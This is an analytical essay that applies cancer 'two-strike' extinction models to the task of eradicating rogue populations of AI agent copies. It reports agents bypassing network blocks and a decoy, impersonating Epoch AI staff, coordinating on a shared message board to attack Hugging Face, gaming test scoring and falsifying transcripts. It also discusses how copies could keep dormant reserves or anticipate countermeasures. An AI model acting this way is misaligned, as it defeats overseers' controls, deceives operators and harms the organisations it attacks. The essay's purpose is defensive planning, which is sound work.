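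Doctors usually switch a patient to a second drug only once the tumour is visibly growing again. Gatenby, Zhang and Brown argued in *First Strike–Second Strike Strategies in Metastatic Cancer* (2019) that this misses the best time to switch. In their version of extinction therapy, doctors switch near the nadir, the smallest size a population reaches before it regrows. The second drug might then eliminate a tumour that it could barely have shrunk at full size.

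Their example from nature is the heath hen, a large bird that was once common on the east coast of North America. Hunting and habitat loss had reduced it to 50 birds by 1870, all on the island of Martha's Vineyard. With protection, the population recovered to about 2,000 by 1915. Then a fire destroyed part of the breeding area, several winters were unusually harsh, and a poultry disease arrived. The last bird died in 1932. Those later events would hardly have mattered to the original population.

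The heath hen fits the proposal only loosely, because its numbers had risen fortyfold before the fire. It was still vulnerable because every bird lived in one small area. A rogue population that regrew from a few survivors could have a similar weakness if every copy depended on one hosting company.

Childhood leukaemia is a closer match. Treatment starts with one set of drugs, moves immediately to new ones, and continues through two more phases. Doctors developed this highly successful sequence over decades of trials, without any theory of extinction. Gatenby and colleagues also cite osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. About 80% of children treated with surgery alone developed lethal secondary tumours within two years, but chemotherapy after surgery cut that to as little as 10%. These results show that it is worth treating a cancer nobody can see. They are weaker evidence about timing, because the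 patients who did better also received more treatment.

*Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy* (Patil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that three small trials are testing the approach in a soft-tissue cancer, prostate cancer and breast cancer. No one has yet proven that switching treatments when the tumor is near its smallest cures more patients.

### A model of two strikes

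Patil and colleagues used mathematics and computer simulation to work out the best time to switch. Their model has four types of cell: sensitive to both drugs (*S*), resistant only to the first (*R*₁), resistant only to the second (*R*₂), and resistant to both. The first drug stops when the second starts, at time *τ*. The tumour recovers if any cell that can survive the second drug founds a lasting line of descendants. The chance that this never happens, so that the tumour dies out, is

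*P* = e^(−*π*(*A* + *B* + *C*))

Here *π* is the chance that the descendants of one such cell persist instead of dying out through bad luck. The other three terms count the cells that might rescue the tumour:

- *A* = *R*₂(*τ*), the number of cells resistant only to the second drug at the time of the switch.
- *B* = ∫(*μ*₁*R*₂ + *μ*₂*R*₁) d*t* from 0 to *τ*, the number of cells that become resistant to both drugs before the switch.
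- *C* = *μ*₂ ∫(*S* + *R*₁) d*t* from *τ* onwards, the number of cells that become resistant to the second drug after the switch.

The rates *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are a cell's chances per day of acquiring resistance to the first and second drug. All three counts are averages. The formula contains an exponential because the chance of having no successful rescues is e^(−*m*) when the average number is *m*.

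By default, the tumour starts with a million sensitive cells, 100 resistant to each drug and none resistant to both. Sensitive cells divide about once a day, resistance halves that rate, and all cells die at a rate of 0.1 a day. Each drug adds 2 a day to the death rate of cells that don't resist it. The chance of acquiring resistance to either drug is 2.5 in a million per day.

Patil and colleagues also give a simpler version without competition for space. With the default values, sensitive cells decline at 1.1 a day under the first drug, while cells resistant to it grow at 0.4 a day. Cells resistant only to the second drug decline fastest, at 1.6 a day, because their resistance slows their growth and doesn't help them until the second drug is given.

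The table below applies this version to four switching dates. It assumes that every potential rescuer succeeds (*π* = 1), so it somewhat understates the chances of extinction.

| Day of switch | Cells left | *A* | *B* | *C* | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37,000 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 35% |
| 7 (nadir) | 2,100 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 98% |
| 15 | 37,000 | Almost 0 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 75% |
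| 23 | 1,000,000 | Almost 0 | 6.2 | 1.6 | Under 0.1% |

The tumour is the same size on days 3 and 15, but switching drugs on day 15 is more than twice as likely to succeed. On day 3 the main danger is cells that already resist the second drug, which the first drug is still killing. By day 15 those cells are almost certainly gone, and the main danger is cells that have become resistant to both drugs. These accumulate more slowly, so switching a little late is usually better than switching early, but waiting until the tumour returns to its original size is hopeless.

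The full model gave similar results. The best time to switch was slightly before or after the nadir, and the difference was usually too small to show up in simulations. Switching after the nadir usually worked better than switching before it at the same tumour size. This advantage disappeared when the tumour started with no cells resistant to the second drug.

### Survivors that already resist the second strike

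Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, reached similar conclusions with a different simulation. They simulated 50 patients, each with a tumour of about a million cells, and reran each patient's treatment 100 times from the moment of the switch. Switching at the nadir was generally a good strategy, but it almost always failed if cells resistant to the second drug were still present. Keeping such patients on the first drug a little longer could remove those cells and make extinction much more likely.

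In a larger set of simulations, Dabi and colleagues found that whether any cell already resisted the second drug predicted extinction better than the tumour's size at the switch. At the best switching time, 99% of tumours without such cells died out. None died out if more than one cell in a thousand was resistant. The difference may be less sharp in real tumours, because the simulated ones had so few cells at their smallest size that even a handful of resistant cells made up a sizeable share.

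To decide when to strike, defenders therefore need to know how many copies survive and whether the next countermeasure can reach all of them. A population of 500 copies that the next countermeasure can reach may be a better target than one of 50 that includes a few it cannot reach.

Copies that can survive both strikes are more dangerous still. Patil and colleagues assume that a tumour has no doubly resistant cells at the start, because extinction would otherwise be highly improbable. The earlier example of termination and clean-up does not meet that condition, because 100 copies on owned hardware can survive both strikes. If each had a 5% chance of founding a lasting line of copies, the population would recover more than 99% of the time, whenever the second strike came.

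### How large a population two strikes can eradicate

With the default values and no competition for space, Patil and colleagues found that switching drugs at the nadir gave a 95% chance of extinction if the tumour started with no more than about seven million cells. A single drug gave the same chance only if the tumour was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller. Above 100 million cells, the chance of extinction with two drugs never exceeded 40%.

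A gram of tumour can contain up to a billion cells, so 100 million cells may weigh only a tenth of a gram. Many cancers that have spread weigh well over 100 grams in total. Patil and colleagues expect more strikes to help with larger tumours, but they modelled only two strikes in total.

An AI population is unlikely to approach 100 million copies soon, but the limit also depends on how often copies adapt. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy had a one in a thousand chance per day of finding protection against each countermeasure, instead of 2.5 in a million. In the simpler version of the model, a population of fewer than 70,000 would be as hard to eradicate as 100 million cells.

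### A weaker first strike

A weaker first strike can give defenders more room for error in timing the second. Patil and colleagues compared a strong first drug, which added a death rate of 2 a day, with a weak one, which added 1.2. The highest chance of extinction was 99% with the strong drug and 94% with the weak one. But when doctors switched drugs before the nadir, starting with the weak drug gave at least an 80% chance of extinction over a wider range of tumour sizes. The weak drug took longer to shrink the tumour to any given size, so cells resistant to the second drug had more time to die off.

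The benefit depends on resistance making cells less fit and on some cells already resisting the second drug at the start. It also depends on the unit of measurement, because the strong drug is expected to give the longer window when the window is measured in days. Doctors who can measure the tumour can reasonably want a good chance over a range of tumour sizes, but a defender who can track only elapsed time would prefer a window that is long in days.

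Dabi and colleagues assumed that resistance carries no penalty, and found that using the weaker drug first made extinction less likely. For AI copies, the penalty would vary. Spare bank accounts are expensive to keep, while a changed file name uses almost no resources. Deliberately making the first strike weaker is therefore risky unless defenders know that maintaining protection against the second strike carries a large penalty.

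### Why an earlier model favoured striking sooner

In a 2020 model by Gatenby and others, the best time for the second strike was while the tumour was still shrinking. Patil and colleagues trace the disagreement to different assumptions. In the 2020 model, the second strike was a single, instantaneous cut that affected all tumours equally, and the first drug continued afterwards. Patil and colleagues put the cut at 20%, while Dabi and colleagues, who include Gatenby, put it at 40%.

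An early second strike lowers the tumour's size at every later point, including its minimum, so the tumour spends longer at a size where it risks dying out. A late strike arrives when the tumour is larger and more resistant to the first drug. No cells resist the second strike, so there is no reason to wait for resistant cells to die off before using it. But striking extremely early is wasteful, because crowding is still slowing the tumour's growth.

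Such a small cut can cause extinction only because the 2020 model includes a critical size, below which even fully resistant cells die faster than they divide. Suppose the first strike would leave 600 copies at the nadir and the critical size is 500. Removing 20% leaves 480, and the population then shrinks on its own. Without a critical size, the 480 survivors would regrow, and if the population doubles weekly, losing 20% would delay its recovery by only a little over two days.

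Defenders' second strike might be continuous or one-off. A detection signature that stays in use is like the continuing drug in the model by Patil and colleagues, while a single raid on one hosting company is like the one-off cut. The raid would be much more useful if small groups of AI agents could not sustain themselves.

### A critical size for cooperating agents

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, having more agents helps the search for ways into new machines because agents that share discoveries can avoid repeating one another's work. As evidence of such cooperation, they cite the agents that broke into Hugging Face and used a message board to share information about vulnerabilities.

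All *N* agents make one joint attempt to gain computing power in each round, which lasts *h* units of time. The population changes according to

*h* × d*N*/d*t* = *N* × (*G* × *p*(*N*) − *L*)

Here *p*(*N*) is the chance that the joint attempt succeeds, *G* is the average number of new agents each existing agent adds after a success, and *L* is the share of agents lost in each round. The population grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than *L*/*G* and shrinks if it is smaller.

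The chance of success rises with the size of the group:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

A tested group of *N*₀ agents succeeds with probability *p*₀, and *β* measures how much extra agents help. Crawley and Tanaka derive this by treating a break-in as a search through branching choices. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by the number of branches, but removes only a fixed fraction of the remaining failures. More agents therefore always help, but each addition helps less than the last. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *L*/*G* gives the critical size, *M*:

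*M* = *N*₀ × ((1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *L*/*G*))^(1/*β*)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The loss-to-gain ratio is 0.20 and *β* is 0.035, so doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. With these values, the formula gives a critical size of about 463. So the 16 agents would die out, and a laboratory that tested no more than 16 would never see the population grow.

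### Keeping the pressure on

Defenders can raise the critical size by removing agents faster or making new ones harder to add. If the loss-to-gain ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and everything else stays the same, the critical size goes from 463 to about 2,900. A population of 2,000, which would otherwise have grown, now shrinks.

The pressure has to last until the number of agents falls below the old critical size of 463. Their number then keeps shrinking after the pressure lifts. If it lifts earlier, while 1,000 agents remain, their number starts to grow.

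Suppose that a success adds one new agent for each existing one, so that *G* is 1, and that a round takes a day. According to the equation, 2,000 agents would fall to 463 in about 59 days at a ratio of 0.25, and in about 19 days at 0.30. A second strike that removed 77% of the 2,000 would leave about the same number immediately.

The equation follows averages, and a real population might do better than average. A group of 2,000 has about a 24% chance of success in any one round, and with these values a single success could add enough agents to bring it back above 2,900. Defenders would be safer using the pressure to gain time for another strike than relying on it to eliminate the remaining agents.

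Breaking up the population could also help, if the model is right. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer* notes that when a decline splits a species into isolated groups, each group is more vulnerable to chance events than the whole population was. For cooperating agents, isolation would also remove the benefit of numbers. At the original ratio of 0.20, a single group of 2,000 would grow, but five groups of 400 would all shrink if they could not communicate. Network blocking might therefore do more damage than its effect on individual copies suggests, although one open route between the groups could undo it.

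### How far to trust the threshold

These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Crawley and Tanaka describe their model as a toy theory, and nobody has measured its main quantities for a rogue population. The closest data they found come from a test in which 1, 4 or 16 agents tried to exploit known software vulnerabilities. Fitting the model to those results gives values of *β* from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other values in the example unchanged, the critical size would range from about 90 to 1,800. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and none of the tests involved establishing new copies.

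The shape of the relationship is uncertain too. If coordination makes extra agents less productive, the critical size in the example rises to about 1,700. If a shared bottleneck caps the group's work, the group may not grow at any size. If crowding eventually makes the whole group less effective, it grows only between about 760 and 2,600 agents. A strike that cut such a population from 5,000 to 2,000 would move it from decline into growth. However, Crawley and Tanaka point out that large groups could avoid this congestion by leaving some agents idle or splitting into independent teams.

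More basically, agents may not need one another. If each works alone and succeeds with probability *q*, the population grows whenever *q* is greater than *L*/*G*, however few agents there are. A single survivor could then rebuild the population, as in the model by Patil and colleagues.

The agents in the Palisade tests needed no help from one another, but their targets were easy. Researchers could test whether numbers matter against harder targets by having groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents attack the same defended network, then comparing how many new copies each group established per agent. Until someone runs that experiment, defenders would be unwise to stop just because only a few copies seem to remain.

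### Estimating a nadir that nobody can see

A population is hardest to count at its nadir, the smallest size it reaches under the first strike, which is also when the count matters most. In cancer, the tumour may be too small to appear on a scan. Dabi and colleagues add that doctors may recognise the nadir only after the tumour has started to grow again. In their simulations, delaying the second strike until the tumour was 10% above its minimum size still gave more than a 90% chance of extinction, and delaying until it was 150% above gave about 80%. A short delay to confirm the nadir was therefore acceptable in these simulations.

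Doctors treating prostate cancer can use a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level indicates roughly how much cancer remains. Gatenby and colleagues proposed adding the next drug once hormone treatment had brought PSA down as far as it would go. Defenders have several possible substitutes for PSA, though nobody appears to have tested them on a population of AI agents:

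| Possible measure | What it would track | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to a sinkhole | Copies looking for old contacts | It falls when copies find another way to communicate |
| Refused applications for cloud accounts | Copies trying to rent machines | It may rise after account closures even though fewer copies remain |
| Attacks on decoy machines | Copies trying to spread | It misses dormant copies and may include other attackers |
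| Matches for a signature kept secret | Running copies with a particular feature | It misses copies that lack the feature |

A useful measure must be independent of the first strike. After a cloud company closes every account that fits a certain pattern, the number of such accounts will drop to almost zero, even if many copies have moved elsewhere.

Defenders could use two independent signatures to estimate how many copies neither has detected. If one detects 60 copies, the other detects 50, and 20 of these are the same, the second has detected a third of the first one's copies. It has probably detected about a third of the whole population too, which would put the total at around 150. As before, the estimate is too low if both signatures tend to miss the same copies.

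Small counts are also noisy. If defenders can see 5% of the surviving copies, they see about five when 100 survive. If the population then grows to 150, there is about a 24% chance that they see five or fewer and conclude that it has not grown.

The date of the nadir may be easier to predict than to observe. Patil and colleagues suggest that doctors could measure how fast a tumour shrinks and estimate the number and growth rate of the resistant cells. The nadir comes when vulnerable copies are disappearing as fast as protected copies are being added. If *V* vulnerable copies decline at a rate *v* and *W* protected copies grow at a rate *w*, it arrives after ln(*vV*/*wW*) / (*v* + *w*) days.

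In an illustrative example, a financial freeze hits 10,000 copies. The vulnerable copies halve every three days as their bills fall due, while 100 protected copies double every week. The population reaches its lowest point after about 16 days, with some 730 copies left. If there were 200 protected copies, the lowest point would come only two days earlier. If the vulnerable copies took six days to halve, it would come almost six days later. The date depends less on the number of protected copies, which is hard to count, than on how quickly the vulnerable ones disappear, which defenders have a better chance of measuring.

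Account termination works so quickly that the number of copies reaches its lowest point almost immediately. But an immediate clean-up would miss copies that had not yet reappeared on compromised machines, of which there were 720 in the earlier example. Defenders would want to wait until most of these had arrived, but act before they had made many new copies. Nobody knows how long the copies would take to arrive. At the speed of the Palisade tests it could be hours, though finding suitable machines might make it much longer.

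Waiting for the population to shrink to a fixed size is a risky way to time the second strike. In nearly all the simulations where Patil and colleagues set the switching size below the nadir, the tumour never became that small, so the second drug never started. In the financial freeze example, the population never falls below about 730 copies, so defenders who waited for fewer than 500 would never launch the second strike. They would also need a deadline, a little after the predicted nadir, at which they would strike whatever the count.

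## How planning and shared learning weaken the biological model

A cancer cell cannot find out that the doctor intends to change drugs next month. Even if it could, it would have no way to prepare or to warn other cells. The medical and pest-control models behind many of the earlier examples take this for granted. They rest on five premises:

- Resistance arises without foresight. Mutations are accidents, and the drug affects which of them spread.
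- Resistance passes mainly from parent to offspring.
- Resistance usually has a cost, such as slower growth.
- The population cannot anticipate the next treatment.
- No member hides in reserve on purpose.

The five premises are simplifications even in biology. Bacteria can pass resistance genes to unrelated neighbours, and some cells survive antibiotics by lying dormant, though they don't plan to. AI agents could break all five premises much more thoroughly. Some of these failures would only change how defenders should design a sequence of countermeasures, but others would remove the reason to expect it to work.

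### Looking for another way in

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the agents had to find the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Their instructions included repeated orders never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website. Within three hours they had sent 36,411 requests to a decoy interface set up by Epoch, along with 487 messages, some signed with the names of real Epoch employees.

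Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three such events that month and says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified which models took part.

After the first event, the two organisations moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents recognised the copy and reached the real site despite a redirection meant to keep them off it. Blocking the addresses they had used didn't stop them, because one agent found another that worked. A further control prevented direct connections, but an agent got round it by having an outside service fetch the public pages.

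The agents had defeated three countermeasures in a row, but all three were network measures, and the same general skill, looking for another route, worked against each. A bacterium's resistance usually depends on a particular mutation, whereas an agent that gets round one block may be better at getting round others it has never met. This makes it more important for the next countermeasure to target a different need. In a separate test, agents disabled a mock connection control in all three complete runs, but there was no network for them to reach.

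The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June preprint by Jonas Guan, Nicolas Papernot and others, generates a different attack for each machine it meets. It runs an open model on the machines it has hijacked, so the attacker pays nothing for each new infection. The researchers ran 15 seven-day experiments on a closed network of 33 machines, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62%, and some chains of copies reached seven generations. It also used public security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended.

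Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a passage, apparently from the same preprint, in which other copies try again when a machine resists, each reasoning from scratch, until one succeeds. The copies don't have to learn from the failure for this to work. They only have to try different things. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. In that respect the worm still resembles a population of bacteria, although its variations are informed guesses rather than random mutations.

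The researchers used a deliberately vulnerable network and did not optimise the worm to avoid detection. Isolating machines, fixing flaws and cancelling stolen credentials would still stop it from spreading. The 62% figure is therefore a poor predictor of how the worm would perform against an active defence.

Both experiments cast doubt on the fixed rate of adaptation in the two-strike cancer model by Patil and colleagues. In the model, cells acquire resistance to the second drug at the same rate whether or not they have received the first. Agents search hardest when they are blocked, so the first strike could lead them to find ways to survive the second sooner. A sequence could still work, but defenders would have less time between strikes than a model fitted to an undisturbed population would predict.

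### What one agent learns, others can use

The best evidence of shared learning comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store and began leaving messages there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were taking part. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

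Discoveries spread quickly among these agents, although they had no parents to inherit them from. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the board and the earlier agents' work. The board's founder gave a file of research to one newcomer, which had arrived about ten hours after the board began. That newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents, and while it was active it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some finer details are uncertain because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

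Shared learning makes the number of copies that adapt to a countermeasure vary much more. Suppose each copy has a one in 10,000 chance per day of discovering how to survive a particular countermeasure. In a population of 1,000 that shares nothing, fewer than one copy on average will know how after a week. If every discovery reaches all copies immediately, there is about a 50% chance that all 1,000 will know by then, and otherwise none will.

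A first strike that cut the population from 1,000 copies to 100 would reduce the chance of at least one discovery from 50% to about 7%, because fewer copies would be searching. Splitting the 1,000 copies into ten equal groups that couldn't communicate would leave that chance at 50%, but each discovery would protect only the 100 copies in its group. Both results favour an early strike that removes copies or separates them, even if the survivors can learn.

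The cancer model's forecast of extinction is harder to defend, because it depends on double resistance being rare. If one AI copy knows how to survive strike A and another knows how to survive strike B, they can share that knowledge. If an AI population started, like the model's tumour, with 100 members protected against each strike, it might contain many doubly protected copies before the second strike arrived.

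That is true only of protection that consists of knowledge. A thousand copies can use the same trick, but they can't all run on the same GPU. The eight classes of adaptation described earlier differ in how much of their protection a copy can pass on. The entries below are inferences:

| Adaptation | What a copy can give to others |
|---|---|
| Altered code, decentralised communication | Nearly all of the protection, at almost no cost |
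| New identities | The method, though many copies using one identity would be easy to link |
| Compromised machines | A way in, until the owner closes it, and whatever room the machine has |
| Other payment methods | The method, but any money given away is gone |
| Owned hardware | A share of a fixed amount of computing |
| Human helpers | An introduction to someone with limited time and money |
| Dormancy | The method, but each copy still needs somewhere to store its weights |

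Defenders can therefore trust the biological model more for the lower rows of the table than for the first row. For altered code, they would be safer assuming that whatever one copy discovers, every copy it can contact also knows.

### Protection that costs little to keep

Sharing also lets agents use an adaptation without repeating the risky experiments that led to it. In the July incident, some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. By contrast, bacteria that inherit resistance may also grow more slowly for many generations.

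This weakens one argument for waiting until the nadir. In the cancer model, waiting helps because cells that resist only the second drug die off under the first. AI copies that know how to survive the second strike might also disappear during the first, but any notes they had shared would remain. Defenders might still wait for copies to reappear somewhere the next strike can reach, as in the earlier example of termination and clean-up, but they shouldn't expect knowledge to fade in the meantime.

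Knowledge might even outlast a whole population. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* relays an account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in which three groups of agents formed in succession inside OpenAI's training runs over three months. Each disappeared, and the next re-formed from traces its predecessor had left. The account is second-hand, and METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training. If the account is right, a clean-up that removes every copy but leaves their notes would give the next population a head start.

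However, defenders who find a shared board might learn more by reading it quietly before they delete the notes. The board that spread discoveries among 1,200 agents also left investigators a record of what the agents had found. SiliconANGLE describes a separate case in which AI agents left messages for one another on a wiki. When a moderator began deleting the messages in June, the agents made backup pages, although the activity apparently ended soon afterwards.

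Such a record can be incomplete or false. The July agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Records kept on systems that the agents can't reach would be more reliable.

### Members held back on purpose

Nobody has documented a population of AI agents that deliberately kept dormant copies to survive a countermeasure. The closest behaviour in the July incident was that agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task. Many agents believed that seeing an answer obtained by cheating would disqualify them, and they wanted the newcomers to stay eligible. The backup pages on the wiki were also a kind of reserve, but neither case involved storing a model's weights.

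If a population deliberately kept dormant copies in reserve, a count of zero running copies would not show that it had been eradicated. Suppose it had stored ten dormant copies on different machines, and each had an independent 90% chance of being wiped before it restarted. The chance that at least one would restart would still be about 65%.

The reserve would also have weaknesses. A dormant copy can't earn money, hijack machines or follow what defenders are doing. If it were dormant throughout a six-month campaign, its knowledge would be six months out of date when it restarted, unless other copies had left notes for it. Detection signatures and customer checks introduced during the campaign might therefore still work against it, as long as defenders had left them running. A reserve mainly changes how long the sequence has to last, which is a reason to keep the cheaper measures in force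 after the visible population has gone.

### What planning cannot supply

These agents were all working on tasks that people had given them, and none faced a campaign to eliminate it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that their actions were misaligned with the goals of those tasks. Both descriptions fit agents that tried to pass a test by forbidden means. Fortune thought that they were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data, but METR, which later had access to the transcripts, concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

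The conditions also encouraged persistence. One of the main models in the July incident was an internal model that OpenAI called highly persistent, and the agents were running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's technical report says its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. In October, the testers told the agents never to give up. Neither case shows how hard agents would work to keep themselves running without such an instruction.

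More importantly, neither group had to find its own computers. Many of the July agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack wound down. Several hundred agents had shared their knowledge and divided up their work, but this did not keep them running. They may not have tried to continue elsewhere, so this is only weak evidence about what a population trying to survive could do.

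Planning does not remove the need for hardware, money or time. If 100 copies share $5,000 and each rents a GPU for $1 an hour, they can run for 50 hours. By planning, they might shut down 90 copies so that the other ten could run for about three weeks, but those ten would still have to find more money or free computing within that time.

Time before a strike is more useful to a planner than time after it. The owners of the Garantex exchange had its successor ready before the seizure. A rogue population could use a quiet month to set up spare accounts and build savings. It could also steal what it needed, as the worm did, so any attempt to deny it hardware would have to include taking back hijacked machines.

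Most premises of the biological model failed to hold for human criminals long before AI agents appeared. Spammers and the developers of Conficker planned and learned, yet complaints against sellers of counterfeit software still worked because replacing a bank account was slow and costly. The case for sequencing therefore doesn't depend entirely on opponents that can't plan or learn, but it does depend on some resources staying slow to replace. Nobody knows how many of the delays that held up human criminals would hold up an AI.

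### Keeping the next strike secret

When copies can prepare, the overlap ratio between two countermeasures depends partly on what the copies expect. In the earlier example, A left 1,000 of 10,000 copies, and B would leave 10% of those if the two were independent. Now suppose that a copy that prepares for B has an 80% chance of surviving it, and that each copy can afford to prepare for only one measure:

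| What the copies expect | Copies left after B | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so none prepares | 100 | 1 |
| One of four measures, equally likely | 275 on average | 2.8 |
| One of two measures, equally likely | 450 on average | 4.5 |
| B | 800 | 8 |

Two countermeasures that did not overlap in a laboratory could therefore overlap heavily in use, because the copies had advance information about which one was coming. Secrecy helps most when preparation takes substantial resources. If a copy could prepare for all four measures using few resources, 800 copies would survive whichever one defenders chose.

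Copies might also predict a secret plan by working out which strike would do the most damage. If defenders always drive survivors towards whatever the next strike can reach, copies can easily anticipate this and might go somewhere else. Defenders could respond by sometimes using a weaker measure. Suppose B would leave about 100 of A's survivors if they had prepared for C, and 800 if they had prepared for B. C, the weaker measure, would leave 300 if they had prepared for B and 900 if they had prepared for C. Always using B would leave 800 once the copies had worked that out. Choosing at random, with B used 46% of the time and C the rest, would leave about 530 on average, whichever measure the copies prepared for.

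Agents can read public documents too. The July agents read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours they found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they spent days trying to fool a check that METR believes OpenAI had never implemented.

So hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a countermeasure that didn't exist. Defenders could use bluffs to occupy agents in this way, but a bluff could also provoke attacks. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to defeat the imaginary check, and a bluff that led copies to expect to lose their accounts might drive them to hijack more machines.

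Defenders would need to protect their plans from the agents. In the October experiment, agents tried more than 200 times to reach FrontierMath's evaluation logs, and some impersonated Epoch's staff in writing. A response team should keep the order and dates of its countermeasures off any system the agents might reach, and should confirm requests for that information in person or through a separate channel.

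Secrecy matters much less for some strikes than for others. If a data centre announces that it will cut the power on Friday, the warning helps only copies that can find another machine by then. But a signature that matches a particular startup script could become useless within minutes after copies learn about it. Defenders should reserve secrecy for measures like the signature, use each one against as many copies as possible the first time, and then assume that every surviving copy in contact with the others knows how it worked. Where possible, later strikes should target needs that copies can't meet with knowledge alone, such as processors, electricity and money.

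Even a well-kept secret may not last, because the survivors can infer from the first strike that a campaign has begun. They can then prepare for several possibilities before the second strike, which is one argument for delivering the strikes together.

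## Striking in sequence or all at once

If defenders close cloud accounts today and clean up hijacked machines next month, the surviving copies have a month to multiply, prepare and learn from one another. If they do both today, only copies already protected against both can survive. For countermeasures that don't overlap, this is a serious objection to using a sequence.

### Why rare adaptations favour striking together

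The argument for striking all at once comes from medicine, where doctors often give several drugs together. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* gives the usual calculation. If one cell in a million resists drug A, one in a million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only about one cell in a trillion resists both, so even a large tumour may not contain one.

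A rogue population would be much smaller than a tumour, and protection would probably be much more common. Suppose that 10,000 copies face three countermeasures, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of already being protected against each one. Any one measure alone leaves about 100 copies. With all three at once, there is about a 99% chance that no copy survives.

Striking in sequence gives the same result as striking all at once if nothing changes between strikes, because a copy still needs all three kinds of protection to survive. But suppose the survivors double before each new strike, and each unprotected copy has a 20% chance of finding protection against it in time. The first strike then leaves about 100 copies, the second 42 and the third 17. Some copies are almost certain to survive, whereas strikes with no time between them would almost certainly have eradicated them all.

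Striking all at once also gives copies less to learn from. If copies lose their accounts, money and network connections on the same afternoon, few will remain, and those that do will find it harder to work out which measure caught which copy.

### How one shared adaptation spoils the calculation

Now suppose that one copy in 1,000 also has a single adaptation that protects it against all three measures:

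| Measures used together | Copies left if all protection is independent | Copies left if one in 1,000 also has the shared adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 110 |
| Two | 1 | 11 |
| Three | 0.01 on average | 10 |

With the shared adaptation, the second measure still helps a lot, but the third removes only about one more copy. A fourth or fifth measure with the same weakness would achieve almost nothing. Similarly, a pump that expels both drugs protects a tumour cell from both with a single adaptation.

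Running on a hijacked machine is the most obvious way for AI copies to adapt to several measures at once, since it protects them against account termination, financial freezes and customer checks. To benefit from striking all at once, defenders have to choose measures that target different needs of the copies, just as they would for a sequence.

### Why strikes that start together must also continue

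In the earlier example, where 10% of terminated copies reappeared on compromised machines, termination followed by clean-up left 1,162 of 10,000 copies. If both strikes happen at once and then stop, they leave 1,810, which is no better than doing the clean-up first, because the 720 displaced copies reach the compromised machines after the clean-up has finished. If the clean-up continues while they arrive, it removes 648 of them and the total falls to 1,162 again.

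Striking all at once works better than striking in sequence when account closures would warn the other copies. In the earlier example, termination first left 2,210 copies because the warning cut the clean-up's success rate to 50%. If both strikes start together and the clean-up continues, only the 720 displaced copies have time to use the warning, and 1,450 copies remain. This advantage comes from surprise, and it disappears if defenders can't keep the clean-up going.

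### HIV treatment

HIV treatment is probably the best-known success of simultaneous action. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, doctors commonly gave one or two drugs and changed them when they stopped working, and many patients ended up with virus that resisted several drugs. Since the mid-1990s, standard treatment has combined several drugs at once, typically three. The REX Consortium (2013), in *Heterogeneity of selection and the evolution of resistance*, lists HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as diseases for which combining drugs is recommended.

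Combining drugs works so well because the virus is very unlikely to develop resistance to all of them at once. In rounded numbers, an untreated patient can produce about 10 billion virus particles a day. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of carrying a particular mutation, about 100,000 new particles carry it every day. If resisting three drugs takes three such mutations, and they arise independently, a particle with all three would appear about once every 270 years. When the drugs are given one after another, the virus can acquire the mutations one at a time, and each mutation spreads before the patient starts the next drug.

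The drugs don't cure the infection, however, because the virus persists in dormant cells, where the drugs can't remove it. It usually returns within weeks if the patient stops treatment, so patients take the drugs for life. Dormant AI copies could survive a simultaneous strike in the same way.

### Mixtures and rotations

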